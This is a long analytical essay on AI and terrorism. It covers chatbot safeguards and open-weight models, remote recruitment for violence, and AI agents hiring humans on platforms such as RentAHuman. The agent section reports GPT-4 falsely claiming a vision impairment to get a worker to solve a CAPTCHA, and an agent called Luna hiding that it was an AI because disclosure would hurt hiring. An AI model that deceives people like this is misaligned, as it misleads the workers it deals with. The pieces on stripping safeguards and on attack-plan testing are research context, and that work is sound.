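The sceptics are mainly academics who study terrorism and security. They accept that AI makes some of a terrorist's tasks quicker and easier, but they see little evidence that it has changed the nature of terrorism or made terrorists much more capable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, also predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

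### What a model knows and what it will answer

Hadley distinguishes what a model could explain from what it will explain when asked. A system that can reason like a chemist with a doctorate will also have knowledge of explosives, and a developer can't easily remove that knowledge without making the system worse at chemistry. He therefore expects every leading model to have dangerous knowledge eventually. How much of it reaches an attacker depends on the safeguards, which developers can test and improve between releases. When his organisation sent terrorist requests to 27 models, about a third of the answers contained usable help, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026).

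Hassan argues in NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026) that competition makes companies release products so quickly that they put the country at risk. She says companies should have to show that their safeguards work before release. When the companies pointed out that their newer models were safer, she replied that the older ones "are still out there".

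A company can switch off an old model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model. Hadley considers this the most serious part of the problem. The largest models need expensive hardware, but he points out that someone could run a copy without safeguards in a permissive country and let anyone use it over the internet. He considers open-weight models valuable and doesn't want to ban them, but he wants developers to try removing the safeguards from their own models before release and publish the results.

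Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, suggested in 2025 that AI safeguards might deter people planning attacks until offline versions were readily available (The Independent, *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI*). Capable offline models now exist, so by his reasoning that deterrent should be getting weaker.

### Why the sceptics expect less

The sceptics start from affordance theory. An affordance is something that an object allows a person to do, whether or not its designer intended it. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA made bombs with a cheap Swiss timer sold to remind motorists when their parking would expire. An affordance is false when a tool looks useful for a job but isn't. A chatbot that confidently gives wrong instructions would be one example.

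The theory suggests three questions about any new tool: what can it do, how easily can terrorists get and use it, and what effect would it have, both physically and on the people they want to frighten or win over? Many chatbots are free and all are simple to use, so terrorists can easily adopt them where they have internet access. (In Chad, only about 13 percent of people had it in 2025.) What chatbots can do and what effect they would have depend on the task.

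The sceptics concede the most on propaganda. AI produces text, images and translations faster and more cheaply than people can, and extremist groups already use it for this. But more videos don't necessarily bring more recruits. People ignore most of what they see online and tend to resist messages that clash with their beliefs. Governments and everyone else can also produce more with AI, so terrorists must compete harder for the same attention. Followers may also distrust AI-made material, particularly in jihadist movements that value recognised religious authorities. Hall agrees that al-Qaida might avoid AI for this reason, but he expects a "boom time" for far-right forums and conspiracy theorists.

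The sceptics are more doubtful about recruitment. People usually become terrorists through a messy social process, which technology may help but rarely causes. The sceptics have found no evidence that terrorist groups use AI to target vulnerable people with tailored messages, or that anyone knows how to automate the process with a chatbot. Even Chail intended to kill the Queen before he began talking to his chatbot.

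Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, thinks AI can move people towards violence faster by validating grievances they already have. But she told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence of AI "causally creating more terrorists".

The sceptics think AI clearly saves time on reconnaissance, because it can sort through scattered information about a target much faster than a person with a search engine. But the information was already there, and terrorists have studied targets from their laptops for years. Chatbots also make mistakes. CBS News reports that US government investigators checked chatbots' attack plans against the real locations and found misplaced roads in one plan and high walls blocking the view in another.

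The sceptics point out that terrorists rarely draw on cutting-edge knowledge when planning attacks. They prefer cheap, easy and readily available means, such as knives and vehicles, which require little research. Chemical and biological weapons require a lot of skill as well as knowledge. Al-Qaida spent heavily on them in the 1990s and early 2000s but has never shown a serious ability to use them. The sceptics know of little evidence that anyone could turn a chatbot's answer into a workable new weapon.

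They also cite earlier false alarms. The fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction helped justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In 2009 Barack Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks, yet nobody has confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Terrorists have been quick to adopt new ways of communicating, from newspapers to social media, but much slower to adopt advanced weapons. A chatbot is both a way of communicating and a source of technical advice, so this history doesn't clearly show whether terrorists will be quick or slow to adopt it.

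Hadley accepts most of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. If terrorists like tools that are cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, then an open-weight model without safeguards should suit them very well. He admits that older groups such as al-Qaida have been slow to adopt new technology. But in LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert*, he predicts that the next generation of terrorists will grow up with AI, much as Islamic State did with social media.

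Hadley's point about cheap tools is a good reason to think terrorists will use AI, and the sceptics don't dispute that. They doubt that using it will make terrorists much more dangerous, and Hadley's point doesn't show that it will.

The sceptics may still have underestimated how quickly terrorists would adopt AI. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* says Juelich's findings sharply contradict the prevailing view that jihadists have been slow to use AI. According to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), she argues that AI has moved beyond propaganda and become part of how a terrorist organisation operates. She relies on former members' accounts, and it is easier to show from these that a group used AI than to show how much the group gained from it.

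### Help beyond web search

Hadley concedes that a determined person will eventually find most information without AI. He thinks AI changes how quickly and easily someone can find it, and how complete the result is. A chatbot can also answer follow-up questions, which a web page can't. He told DW that having "a bomb-making coach" is very different from finding a bomb-making manual.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which ran the tests at Hassan's request, gave some support to both sides. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says that the chatbots' information wasn't new but that they turned it into plans within hours, rather than weeks or months. Anthropic questioned whether this showed any advantage over ordinary web searches. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its remit, according to IBTimes UK's *US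 Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. So "weeks or months" is an untimed estimate of how long the work would otherwise take.

Saving time could matter a great deal even if the chatbot reveals nothing new. Suppose that on each day of preparation, a would-be attacker has a 2 percent chance of giving up or being caught by the police. About 30 percent of would-be attackers would still be going after 60 days, compared with about 90 percent after five days. A chatbot that cut the preparation from 60 days to five would triple the number who get through it.

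But suppose research takes up only ten of the 60 days, and the rest are spent finding materials and hesitating. If a chatbot cuts those ten days to one, the share who get through rises only from 30 to 36 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that how much faster research helps terrorists depends on how much of the delay was research.

### What holds attackers back

Besides information, an attacker may need materials, skill and the nerve to go through with it. Suppose 80 percent of would-be attackers can find the information, half can get the materials, half have the skill and 10 percent have the nerve. If these are independent, 20 out of every 1,000 can carry out an attack. Giving everyone the information raises that to 25, while doubling the share who have the nerve instead raises it to 40.

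If so few people have the nerve for violence, Hadley's worry about encouragement matters more than his worry about instructions. He thinks that over a long conversation a chatbot could weaken a user's doubts, correct his mistakes and make him feel that someone takes his plan seriously. These small effects can add up even if no single answer would turn a harmless person into a killer.

Before chatbots, some attackers got this kind of support from people. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW about "virtual planners", who used social media from conflict zones to urge strangers to carry out attacks. He thinks some lone attackers now go to chatbots instead, though he doesn't claim that AI has replaced the human planners. A chatbot could help would-be attackers a lot if they would never have found a human planner, but may add little if they would have found one anyway.

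An armed group, by contrast, already has people prepared to kill, and usually weapons, but it may lack experts. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former Boko Haram fighter who told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Hall also thinks that AI could reduce terrorists' need for human trainers. The sceptics' argument that information isn't the main obstacle is therefore more convincing for a lone teenager than for an organisation with weapons it doesn't fully know how to use. Even an organisation needs more than good advice, though. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports the GAO's statement that whether plans from the chatbots it tested worked would depend on circumstances beyond the information supplied.

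Dass doubts that AI will make attacks more successful or cause many more of them, but he and Hadley both expect more attacks to involve AI in some way. As more people use chatbots, more terrorists will too, so a rise in attacks involving AI wouldn't show which side is right. A better test would be whether people with little skill or support begin to carry out attacks that such people used to fail at.

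### Rare catastrophes and frequent attacks

Hadley and the sceptics both object to policies built around imagined catastrophes, but they have different catastrophes in mind. The sceptics think AI-enabled terrorism is one of the exaggerated threats. They argue that spending on it takes money from other counter-terrorism work, and that cyberattacks by hostile states are more likely and could do more damage. They also worry that public alarm breeds more alarm and pushes governments into bad decisions. Hadley thinks AI-enabled terrorism is neglected while AI safety funders concentrate on scenarios in which a system escapes human control.

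Preparing for an unlikely attack can be rational. A 1 percent yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people means 100 expected deaths a year, the same as 20 attacks a year that kill five people each. If the chance is 0.01 percent, the expected deaths fall to one a year. Nobody knows the true probability, or how much AI changes it.

The same problem arises in deciding which weapons to worry about. If one biological or chemical attack could kill more people than years of bombings and stabbings, studying how chatbots help with bombings might draw attention away from the greater danger. The Independent's *Militant groups are experimenting with AI* calls the possibility that militants will use AI to help make biological or chemical weapons "more concerning" than their use of it for hacking. However, a former CIA agent quoted in the article describes their more sophisticated uses of AI as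 "aspirational".

Hadley, by contrast, thinks AI's help with ordinary terrorist attacks is the neglected risk. The US government has agreements with leading AI companies to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release. He sees no comparable plan to check how models respond to people preparing an ordinary attack, even though such attacks are far more common.

Juelich worries that a group that already relies on AI for everyday operations might also use it for mass-casualty weapons. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, she writes that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional", but some former members told her that the group had previously considered such weapons.

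Al-Qaida, however, had the ambition and the money and still failed. A good enough AI system might have made a difference if it failed because it lacked scientists, but a chatbot's answers wouldn't have been enough if it lacked the right materials or a working laboratory.

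## Whether people commit violence for employers they never meet

Criminal gangs, governments and terrorist groups already recruit people from a distance, and these cases are the best available evidence on whether people would commit violence for an anonymous online account. They include Russian-backed sabotage in Europe, gangs that hire teenagers to kill, websites that claim to sell murder, and Islamic State members who guided attackers by message. They also include the 2017 killing of Kim Jong-nam, because the two women who carried it out said they thought they were in a prank show.

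People did the recruiting in all these cases. The cases can show whether a recruit needs to meet the employer, but not whether software would recruit better or worse than a person.

### The London warehouse fire

On the night of 20 March 2024, two young men set fire to a warehouse in east London from which companies sent aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had ordered the attack. The judge in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) put the damage at about £1.3 million. The fire injured no one, though flats were close by and a lorry driver tried to put it out.

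Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer, organised the fire from Leicestershire. He had contacted Wagner himself and took instructions from anonymous Telegram accounts. One had "Bot" in its name, although the judge described human recruiters behind such accounts. Earl seems to have had no difficulty working for people he couldn't identify.

Much of the recruiting below Earl happened between people who knew each other. He offered the job to a contact, Jake Reeves, who brought in a friend from college, Nii Mensah. Mensah invited Jakeem Rose, who lived near him, and Ugnius Asmena, who found a driver he knew through his mother. Reeves and the three men he helped to recruit didn't know at the time that the job was for Wagner. They were willing to burn down a building for an unknown employer, but the person who asked them was a friend or acquaintance. An AI in Wagner's place would have needed to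 recruit only Earl.

Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000. The court saw no evidence that he received it, and Wagner apparently refused to pay the full fee because the job was clumsy. Mensah was still prepared to consider similar work after he learned who was behind the fire.

Wagner then directed Earl towards a Russian dissident in London. The plans included kidnapping him and attacking his restaurant and wine shop. Police arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the fire, and nobody carried out the second plot. According to the CPS, the prosecution service for England and Wales, Earl received 17 years in prison, Reeves 12, Mensah nine, Rose eight and Asmena seven.

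### The wider Russian campaign

The London fire is one of 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 in a dataset kept by two research organisations, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and GLOBSEC. The organisations attribute all 151 to Russia. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) describes the 172 people identified as perpetrators. About 95 percent had no formal connection to Russian intelligence, and all but one took part at least partly for money. Only 26 were clearly pro-Kremlin. Forty-four had a criminal record, and eleven were under 18.

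Even 26 may overstate the number of believers. ICCT counts Earl's group among them, but the judge found that Earl's main motive was "simple and ugly greed" and thought his pro-Russian remarks might have been role play.

UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that recruits carried out 89 of the first 110 incidents and the authorities foiled the other 21. That 81 percent success rate leaves out everyone recruiters approached who never got as far as a plot. Suppose a recruiter writes to 1,000 people, of whom 990 ignore him, nine take an advance and disappear, and one sets a fire. The dataset would record only one incident, a success. Some of the successes were also minor, such as putting up posters or spraying graffiti.

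Other gaps make the campaign look smaller than it is. German authorities recorded 320 suspected acts of sabotage in 2025 alone but rarely identify those responsible, so researchers can't confidently attribute most of them to anyone. The figures on motive and background also leave out recruits the police never catch, who may be more careful than those they do catch.

Russia seems to hire strangers cheaply for simple jobs and use people it has reason to trust for harder ones. About half of the perpetrators travelled to the target country for the job, and most of them received only a few hundred euros. Perpetrators who believed in the cause often received several thousand, arguably because they were willing to attempt more sophisticated attacks. In November 2025, three Ukrainians blew up a railway line in eastern Poland, and a train narrowly missed the damaged section. One of the three reportedly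 had a long relationship with Russian intelligence.

Many of the other recruits also knew the person who recruited them. Friends played a crucial part in recruiting young people, and refugees from occupied parts of Ukraine often heard from someone they had known before the war who now worked for Russian military intelligence. The campaign is good evidence that people will commit arson for an employer whose identity they don't know, but weaker evidence that they will do it without any personal connection to whoever makes the offer.

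### Teenagers hired to kill

European gangs find people online who will kill someone, which is a much bigger step than burning a warehouse. Europol calls the practice "violence as a service". *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service* (Riehle, 2025) describes young people carrying out threats, assaults or killings for a fee, often on instructions from organisers elsewhere. In April 2025 Europol set up a Swedish-led task force against it, GRIMM, which now covers 11 countries.

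The task force made 280 arrests in its first year (Blackburn, *Europol GRIMM taskforce nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads*, 2026). Investigators also identified more than 1,400 people and 14,000 online accounts linked to the practice (The Brussels Times, *EU Most Wanted list expands as Europol tackles ‘violence-as-a-service’*, 2026).

TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network* breaks down the Europol task force's first 193 arrests. Police suspected 63 people of carrying out violence, 84 of recruiting, 40 of helping in other ways and six of instigating violence. The task force concentrates on recruitment, which may explain why it caught more recruiters than attackers. But if finding attackers does take this many people, gangs have a clear reason to want software that could do it.

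ABC News reports that criminals look for recruits as young as 13. Sweden can't prosecute children under 15, which makes them especially useful to gangs there. Security Management's *Violence-as-a-Service Providers Increasingly Recruit Minors to Carry Out Harmful Acts* adds that some young adult recruits have no criminal record. The research on contract killing suggested that a client had to know which violent people to approach, but these gangs seem to recruit from a wider group.

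One of the main gangs is the Foxtrot network, which began in Sweden. NDTV's *How "Agent 47" Turned European Teenagers Into Real-Life Assassins*, which draws on BBC reporting, says police link it to around 35 murders since 2022. Johannes Natland, a Norwegian teenager, accepted an offer of 270,000 kroner (about £21,000) to kill someone in England. He flew to Manchester, but British police arrested him before he could attack anyone.

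Natland's recruiter, who called himself "Generalen", was 16 and had been living in a children's home. He also recruited a 17-year-old who shot a man dead in southern Sweden, and Atilla Azimov, an 18-year-old who killed a student in Stockholm after mistaking him for the intended victim. Azimov was sentenced to life in prison and was never paid. If a 16-year-old could find three people willing to kill, recruiting them can't require exceptional intelligence or persuasiveness. But he belonged to a criminal network, which may have mattered more than anything he wrote.

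### Murder websites and Islamic State's planners

The dark-web murder sites described earlier seem to suggest that people won't kill for employers they never meet, since the sites took clients' money and killed nobody. Some intended victims were still in danger from the clients themselves. Stephen Allwine, a Minnesota man, paid the site Besa Mafia to have his wife Amy killed. When no killer came, he shot her himself in November 2016. A jury convicted him of murder, and he is serving a life sentence.

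People carry out killings for Foxtrot but not for the sites' customers, probably because the customers pay a stranger in advance, while Foxtrot often never pays. An AI that posted jobs would be in a position more like Foxtrot's.

Islamic State's planners used messages, rather than relying on wages, to encourage and direct supporters in other countries, most of whom already believed in the cause. In May 2015 two gunmen attacked an exhibition of Muhammad cartoons in Garland, Texas, after one of them had been in contact with extremists abroad. They wounded a security guard before police killed them. Rachid Kassim, a French member of Islamic State, guided two men who killed an elderly priest in his church in Normandy in July 2016. He also guided several women who tried and failed to blow up a car near Notre-Dame cathedral that September.

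Islamic State did far more damage when it trained attackers in person before sending them. The team it sent to Paris in November 2015 killed 130 people. But an attacker could kill on that scale without a planner. In July 2016 a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and investigators found no evidence that the group had directed him.

These attacks are famous cases rather than a fair sample, so they can't show how often guided plots succeed. But they make it hard to attribute the number of deaths to the messages, because the Paris team's training and the lorry in Nice seem to have mattered more.

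### The women who said they were deceived

The killing of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, may be a rare case in which an employer tricked people into carrying out the attack itself. On 13 February 2017, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam exposed him to VX, a nerve agent, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. Both women said that men posing as television producers had told them it was a prank. Four North Korean suspects left Malaysia the same day, but the women stayed and were arrested.

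No court settled whether the women were telling the truth. In 2018 the judge found enough evidence of a planned conspiracy to make them answer the murder charge. Prosecutors dropped that charge against Siti Aisyah in March 2019. A few weeks later, Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of causing injury, and she went home that May.

If their account is true, the deception worked because the act didn't look violent. Someone holding a gun or a can of petrol knows roughly what it is for. A nerve agent can pass for a harmless liquid, but few employers can obtain one, and a state probably supplied the one used here. The men had also met the women face to face and filmed pranks with them beforehand. An AI would have to build the same trust through messages, or hire people to do it in person, and those people might have to know the plan.

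In the London case, a jury cleared the driver who took the arsonists to the warehouse, so he may have helped them without knowing what they were going to do.

### Refusals, reports and faked attacks

Some recruits who accept violent work refuse to hurt people, but the work they agree to can still put others in serious danger. Alexander Granovsky, an Israeli, set fire to nine vehicles for a contact who worked for Iranian intelligence. According to Ynetnews' *Cash for chaos*, he told the contact he wouldn't kill or wound anyone, but said he might shoot at homes. Ashton Evans, a Welsh drug dealer whom Earl approached about attacking the dissident's wine shop, agreed to arrange it for £25,000 if no one got hurt, although there were homes above the shop.

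Recruits don't have to share the hatred behind an attack either. Benari (2026) reports that Mohamed Ilyess Akodad firebombed a synagogue after accepting a $15,000 offer (*Montreal synagogue arsonist sentenced to two years in prison*). His motive was drugs, not antisemitism, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Perpetrator of 2024 Montreal synagogue firebomber pleads guilty*. The case is better evidence about why people accept such work than about whether they would accept it from a stranger.

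It is harder to know how often people report an offer. Evans knew about the warehouse fire in advance and told nobody in authority. He received nine years in prison for failing to disclose information about terrorism and for a cocaine offence. In Israel, two men who learned that an Iranian agent wanted a scientist killed did nothing and were convicted of failing to prevent a terrorist act, according to The Times of Israel's *Man sentenced to 13.5 years in jail for Iran espionage*.

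Cases like these will always make silence look common, because someone who reports an offer usually becomes a witness or never appears in the public record, while someone who stays silent may become a defendant. For the race between acceptance and reporting set out earlier, the record shows that some people accept and some keep quiet, but not how often they do either.

The evidence of poor work is much clearer. In September 2024 a team that had travelled from Spain to Lithuania to burn military equipment failed to set it alight. Granovsky told his contact that someone had stolen a uniform he was supposed to obtain. He also abandoned a job photographing a power station when the contact refused him more money. Muhammad Taha, one of the defendants in the other Israeli case, sent the Iranian agent a video that supposedly showed a grenade attack on a Jewish home, but the building was an empty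 house in a Palestinian village.

Human recruiters therefore can't rely on videos as proof either, but an organisation running many cheap attacks may not mind much. Russia can lose several recruits and still get a fire. But when the job is to kill a particular person, a mistake may kill someone else. In March 2025 a teenage recruit in Stockholm shot dead a 16-year-old boy named Rio, whose mother told ABC News he was simply in the wrong place.

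A more recent series of attacks may add to this evidence. They were carried out in the name of Harakat Ashab al-Yamin al-Islamiya, a group whose name was little known before 2026. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, reports that the United States has indicted Mohammad Baqer al-Saadi over some of them. He is allegedly a senior operative of Kata'ib Hezbollah, an Iranian-backed militia in Iraq. The charges are unproven and concern an alleged organiser. The attacks would be relevant here if a trial showed that the attackers were paid strangers and not members of the militia.

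### What an AI would have to replace

Recruits may trust a job from Wagner or Foxtrot because they recognise the name or heard about the job from a friend. An AI has no friends to pass on its offers, but it might need to find only one recruit itself. Once Earl had accepted the London job, the others came through people they knew, and an AI that found someone like him could recruit others the same way. But Earl had gone looking for Wagner, and it isn't clear why anyone would go looking for an unknown AI. It would be easier for the AI to pretend to be an organisation that people already want to work for.

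Some recruits want to serve a cause, and an AI could claim to represent one. Islamic State's recruits wanted to serve a movement, and a Telegram channel that carried Wagner's recruitment messages had more than 500,000 subscribers. Human recruiters already deceive people who have a cause. Russian handlers, for example, have misled far-right extremists about who lived in a house the handlers wanted attacked. But an AI could only impersonate a movement that already exists, and the movement's real members may notice the impostor. Many other recruits only want money and don't need a cause.

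Adnkronos' *Violenza su commissione* (2026) reports Europol's view that young people respond to promises of prestige and belonging as well as money. A gang can offer a teenager a place in a group. A chatbot might provide company and flattery, but an unknown account can't easily raise his standing among his friends. An AI would also struggle to frighten people into violence, but fear wasn't essential in the London case. The judge rejected Earl's claim that Wagner had groomed him and concluded that he mainly wanted money.

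An employer may need less money than the offers suggest. Azimov received nothing, and Mensah probably received little or nothing. An AI with no budget could make the same promises, so it might not have to earn or steal a large fee first. That weakens one reason to doubt that an AI could initiate violence. The AI would still need money for travel or equipment if the recruit couldn't pay for them, and a recruit who was refused payment might talk out of anger.

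**Weapons and practical help.** Foxtrot gave Natland guns, cash, a flight and help with an emergency passport. Police suspect a 21-year-old Swede arrested in Spain in August 2026 of training young recruits to kill and supplying their guns and explosives, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco*. An AI would have to find other people to provide this help, and each of them could cheat it or go to the police. Supplies for arson are much easier to get, and the London recruits bought petrol on the way.

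This may be why remote recruiters have mostly produced fires and individual murders. Even Russia, which has an intelligence service and a supply of explosives, hasn't reliably turned recruits into mass killers. Polish authorities say Russian military intelligence planned to use drones carrying explosives during the 2024 European football championship. A courier moved some of the explosives between countries, but the attack never happened.

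## Whether AI agents can find, instruct and pay people

Wagner and Foxtrot used people to recruit. An AI agent doing this job would have to find someone, explain the task, agree on a price, pay, check the work and handle problems. Testing this with violent work would be unethical, so the evidence comes from odd jobs, shop work and some petty fraud. It concerns what agents can do, not whether they would do it for a violent purpose.

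The best-known early example dates from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. But a researcher used the web on GPT-4's behalf and gave it hints, so the model's part in the hiring was mostly writing the messages.

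### An agent that hired a worker

In 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run small businesses, gave far more of the job to an agent called Bengt and told it to get a gym assembled. Bengt had a phone, a camera and full internet access. According to Progkids, it also had unrestricted use of a bank account and could watch the office's security cameras.

Bengt, an AI agent, searched online for someone to do the job, and a worker arrived by the end of the week. It phoned him with instructions, watched his progress through a camera, paid him ten times the minimum wage and left him a good review. The trial covered every step except recovering from problems, which it didn't really test because nothing seems to have gone badly wrong.

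Bengt never told the worker, Vadim, that it was an AI or that it was watching him. When Andon Labs phoned Vadim afterwards, he said he had guessed that Bengt was an AI because it sounded like a bot. He thought it was funny and had no complaints. So an agent may not need to pass as human to hire someone for harmless work, though a worker with doubts about the job might care more about who was offering it.

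Andon Labs also made the job easier than a criminal one would be. It supplied the money and the cameras, and the work took place at its own office. An AI that paid someone to burn down a building across town would probably have to rely on the recruit's own video as proof, and recruits have faked such videos.

The company's later trials involved longer jobs. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed candidates by phone and hired two full-time workers. The company also ran a café with AI agents. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent read applications, held phone interviews and made offers, according to Fortune (2026).

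Luna sometimes didn't tell candidates that it was an AI because it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. Bengt's omission may not have been deliberate. Luna's is more worrying, because an agent that withholds a fact to get workers to accept a job could also withhold the purpose of an errand.

But Luna had a company's backing, which an unknown account lacks. Fortune reports that Andon Labs formally employs the two shop workers and guarantees their pay. The workers could accept an AI as their manager while placing their trust in a company with a lease and a legal address.

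It is also hard to tell from these trials how often an agent would succeed. Zhu and Cai point out that one completed task shows that something is feasible but gives little evidence of how reliably it works. An agent that managed to hire someone only one time in five would still succeed now and then, and a company is more likely to publicise the successes than the failures.

### A marketplace with few jobs

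RentAHuman should provide much more evidence, because Liteplo and Tani built it for AI agents and claim a large workforce. The Decoder reported a claim of 10,000 users within 48 hours. Soon afterwards the site claimed more than 81,000 workers but only about 80 active agents, or roughly a thousand workers per agent, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, now advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

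Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, tried working on RentAHuman. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), he says that he earned nothing. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents*, no agent contacted him, even when he asked for only $5 an hour, so he began applying for jobs. One offered $10 to listen to a podcast and post about it, but he never heard back.

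An agent called Adi then offered Rogers $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. The delivery turned out to be a marketing stunt by a person promoting a start-up. Rogers lost money on another job because he took a taxi to collect flyers that weren't there.

The German newspaper Die Zeit went further and accused the platform of being little more than a publicity exercise. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) retells the newspaper's investigation, though Artificial Studio uses the story to advertise its own AI tools. Christopher Helm, a researcher, found the site's internal data unprotected and downloaded about 500,000 profiles. More than 400,000 were duplicates, two-thirds of the rest contained only basic details, and every profile showed zero bookings.

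Die Zeit also spoke to three people who had publicly claimed that a bot called Memeothy had hired them. All three had contacted the bot themselves and made the deals on the social network X. When the newspaper wrote to the bot through RentAHuman, it waited more than a week for an answer, which suggests that a person was writing the replies.

Liteplo had boasted on X that the site could become the most profitable domain-name trade of the decade, so Die Zeit suspected that the founders wanted press coverage to raise the domain's price. The founders didn't answer the newspaper's questions. According to Liteplo's profile on the Y Combinator page, the site reached monthly revenue of $20,000 within two weeks, but that money may not have come from employers. Workers could pay $10 a month for verification, so 2,000 paying workers would account for all of it.

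JURIST's legal commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (July 2026) says the platform is real and not a joke. The company says it has since collected data for AI and robotics firms and helped run a laundromat managed by an AI. Both accounts could be right, because Helm's data came from February and a publicity stunt can later find customers. But the company's description of its own customers is weak evidence.

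Even on the least favorable figures, if 100,000 profiles were genuine and a third contained useful details, an agent could choose from about 33,000 people. The site seems to have had too few employers, but we can't infer from that how workers would respond to an employer who wanted something illegal.

### Who posts the jobs

Mehta and Deshkumar give the best picture of what people and software posted. On 20 February 2026 they downloaded all 303 public listings. These offered 12,049 places for workers, because one listing can ask for hundreds of people.

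The site's server records how each listing arrived. People posted 204 through the ordinary web pages. Another 52 came through an interface that lets programs send requests, and 47 came through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. Mehta and Deshkumar call these last two channels programmatic, and together they produced 99 listings, about a third of the total.

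People can use these channels too, so a programmatic listing doesn't prove that an AI decided to hire anyone. Mehta and Deshkumar found many signs of automation. For example, one account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, and several accounts reused the same wording. But a script written by a person would leave the same signs. Conversely, an AI agent can operate a web browser, and the site would then record it as a web user. The number of listings from autonomous AI could therefore be lower or higher than 99.

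Some of the listings do read as though software wrote them. One account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." Another told workers to send their results to an address that always refers to the computer using it, which a person would be unlikely to write. A worker who followed that instruction would have sent the results to their own machine, so the job would have failed.

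About 98 percent or more of the places went unfilled. Mehta and Deshkumar's table of results puts the share filled at 0.8 percent, while their text counts 295 filled places, which would be 2.4 percent. The share filled was lower still for programmatic listings, at 0.3 to 0.4 percent. The median listing attracted 29 applications, so a lack of workers was not the problem.

### Six kinds of abuse

The two researchers separately read every listing and marked those they considered relevant to security. They then sorted these into six classes. The median offers below are per worker.

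| Class | Listings | Median offer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews under another person's profile |
| Reconnaissance and checking facts | 12 | $10 | Phoning an institution to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Getting round login checks | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passcodes |
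| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a paid link |

None of the six involves violence. In the most troubling listing, the worker had to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face, which could be the first step towards hurting someone or a way to deliver a letter. Other listings in the same class look harmless, such as one for meeting a man outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink.

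Mehta and Deshkumar write in their summary that all six kinds of abuse cost a median of $25 per worker. That is the median for all the listings, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars, and four of the six kinds of abuse cost less. The site mostly advertised online work that people could do from home, although its founders promote it as a way for software to act in the physical world. The researchers counted only 14 jobs that required someone to be at a particular place.

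They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between raters, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The paper reports high kappas of 0.86 for whether a listing was relevant to security and 0.81 for its class. But it also reports that the raters disagreed about relevance on 24 of the 303 listings, which can't produce a kappa above about 0.84. If each rater marked about one listing in six as relevant, the kappa would be roughly 0.72. That is still decent agreement, and the difference shouldn't change anyone's view of the site.

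### Seven simple filters

Mehta and Deshkumar also tested whether the site could have caught these listings with simple filters. They wrote seven rules to detect signs such as requests to open accounts, shared passwords, payment or contact outside the platform, and very large numbers of places at a low price. Together the rules flagged 52 listings, of which the researchers considered 51 abusive and one a false alarm.

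This result is weaker than it sounds. The rules were written after the listings had been labelled and were then tested on the same listings, so they may fit this set better than they would fit later listings. Two borderline listings were also classed as abusive after the rules had flagged them. The six classes add up to 35 listings, which is hard to reconcile with the count of 51 abusive ones.

The filters would probably have stopped some crude fraud, but the researchers saw no sign that the site was doing even this much filtering. Violent plans would be harder to stop. Fraudsters often want the same thing from many people and have to describe it in their listings. Someone arranging an attack might only request one photograph of a building, at a normal price, which would give a filter very little to detect. A marketplace would have to examine all of an employer's jobs together, and it would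 still miss any posted elsewhere.

### Paying, checking and recovering

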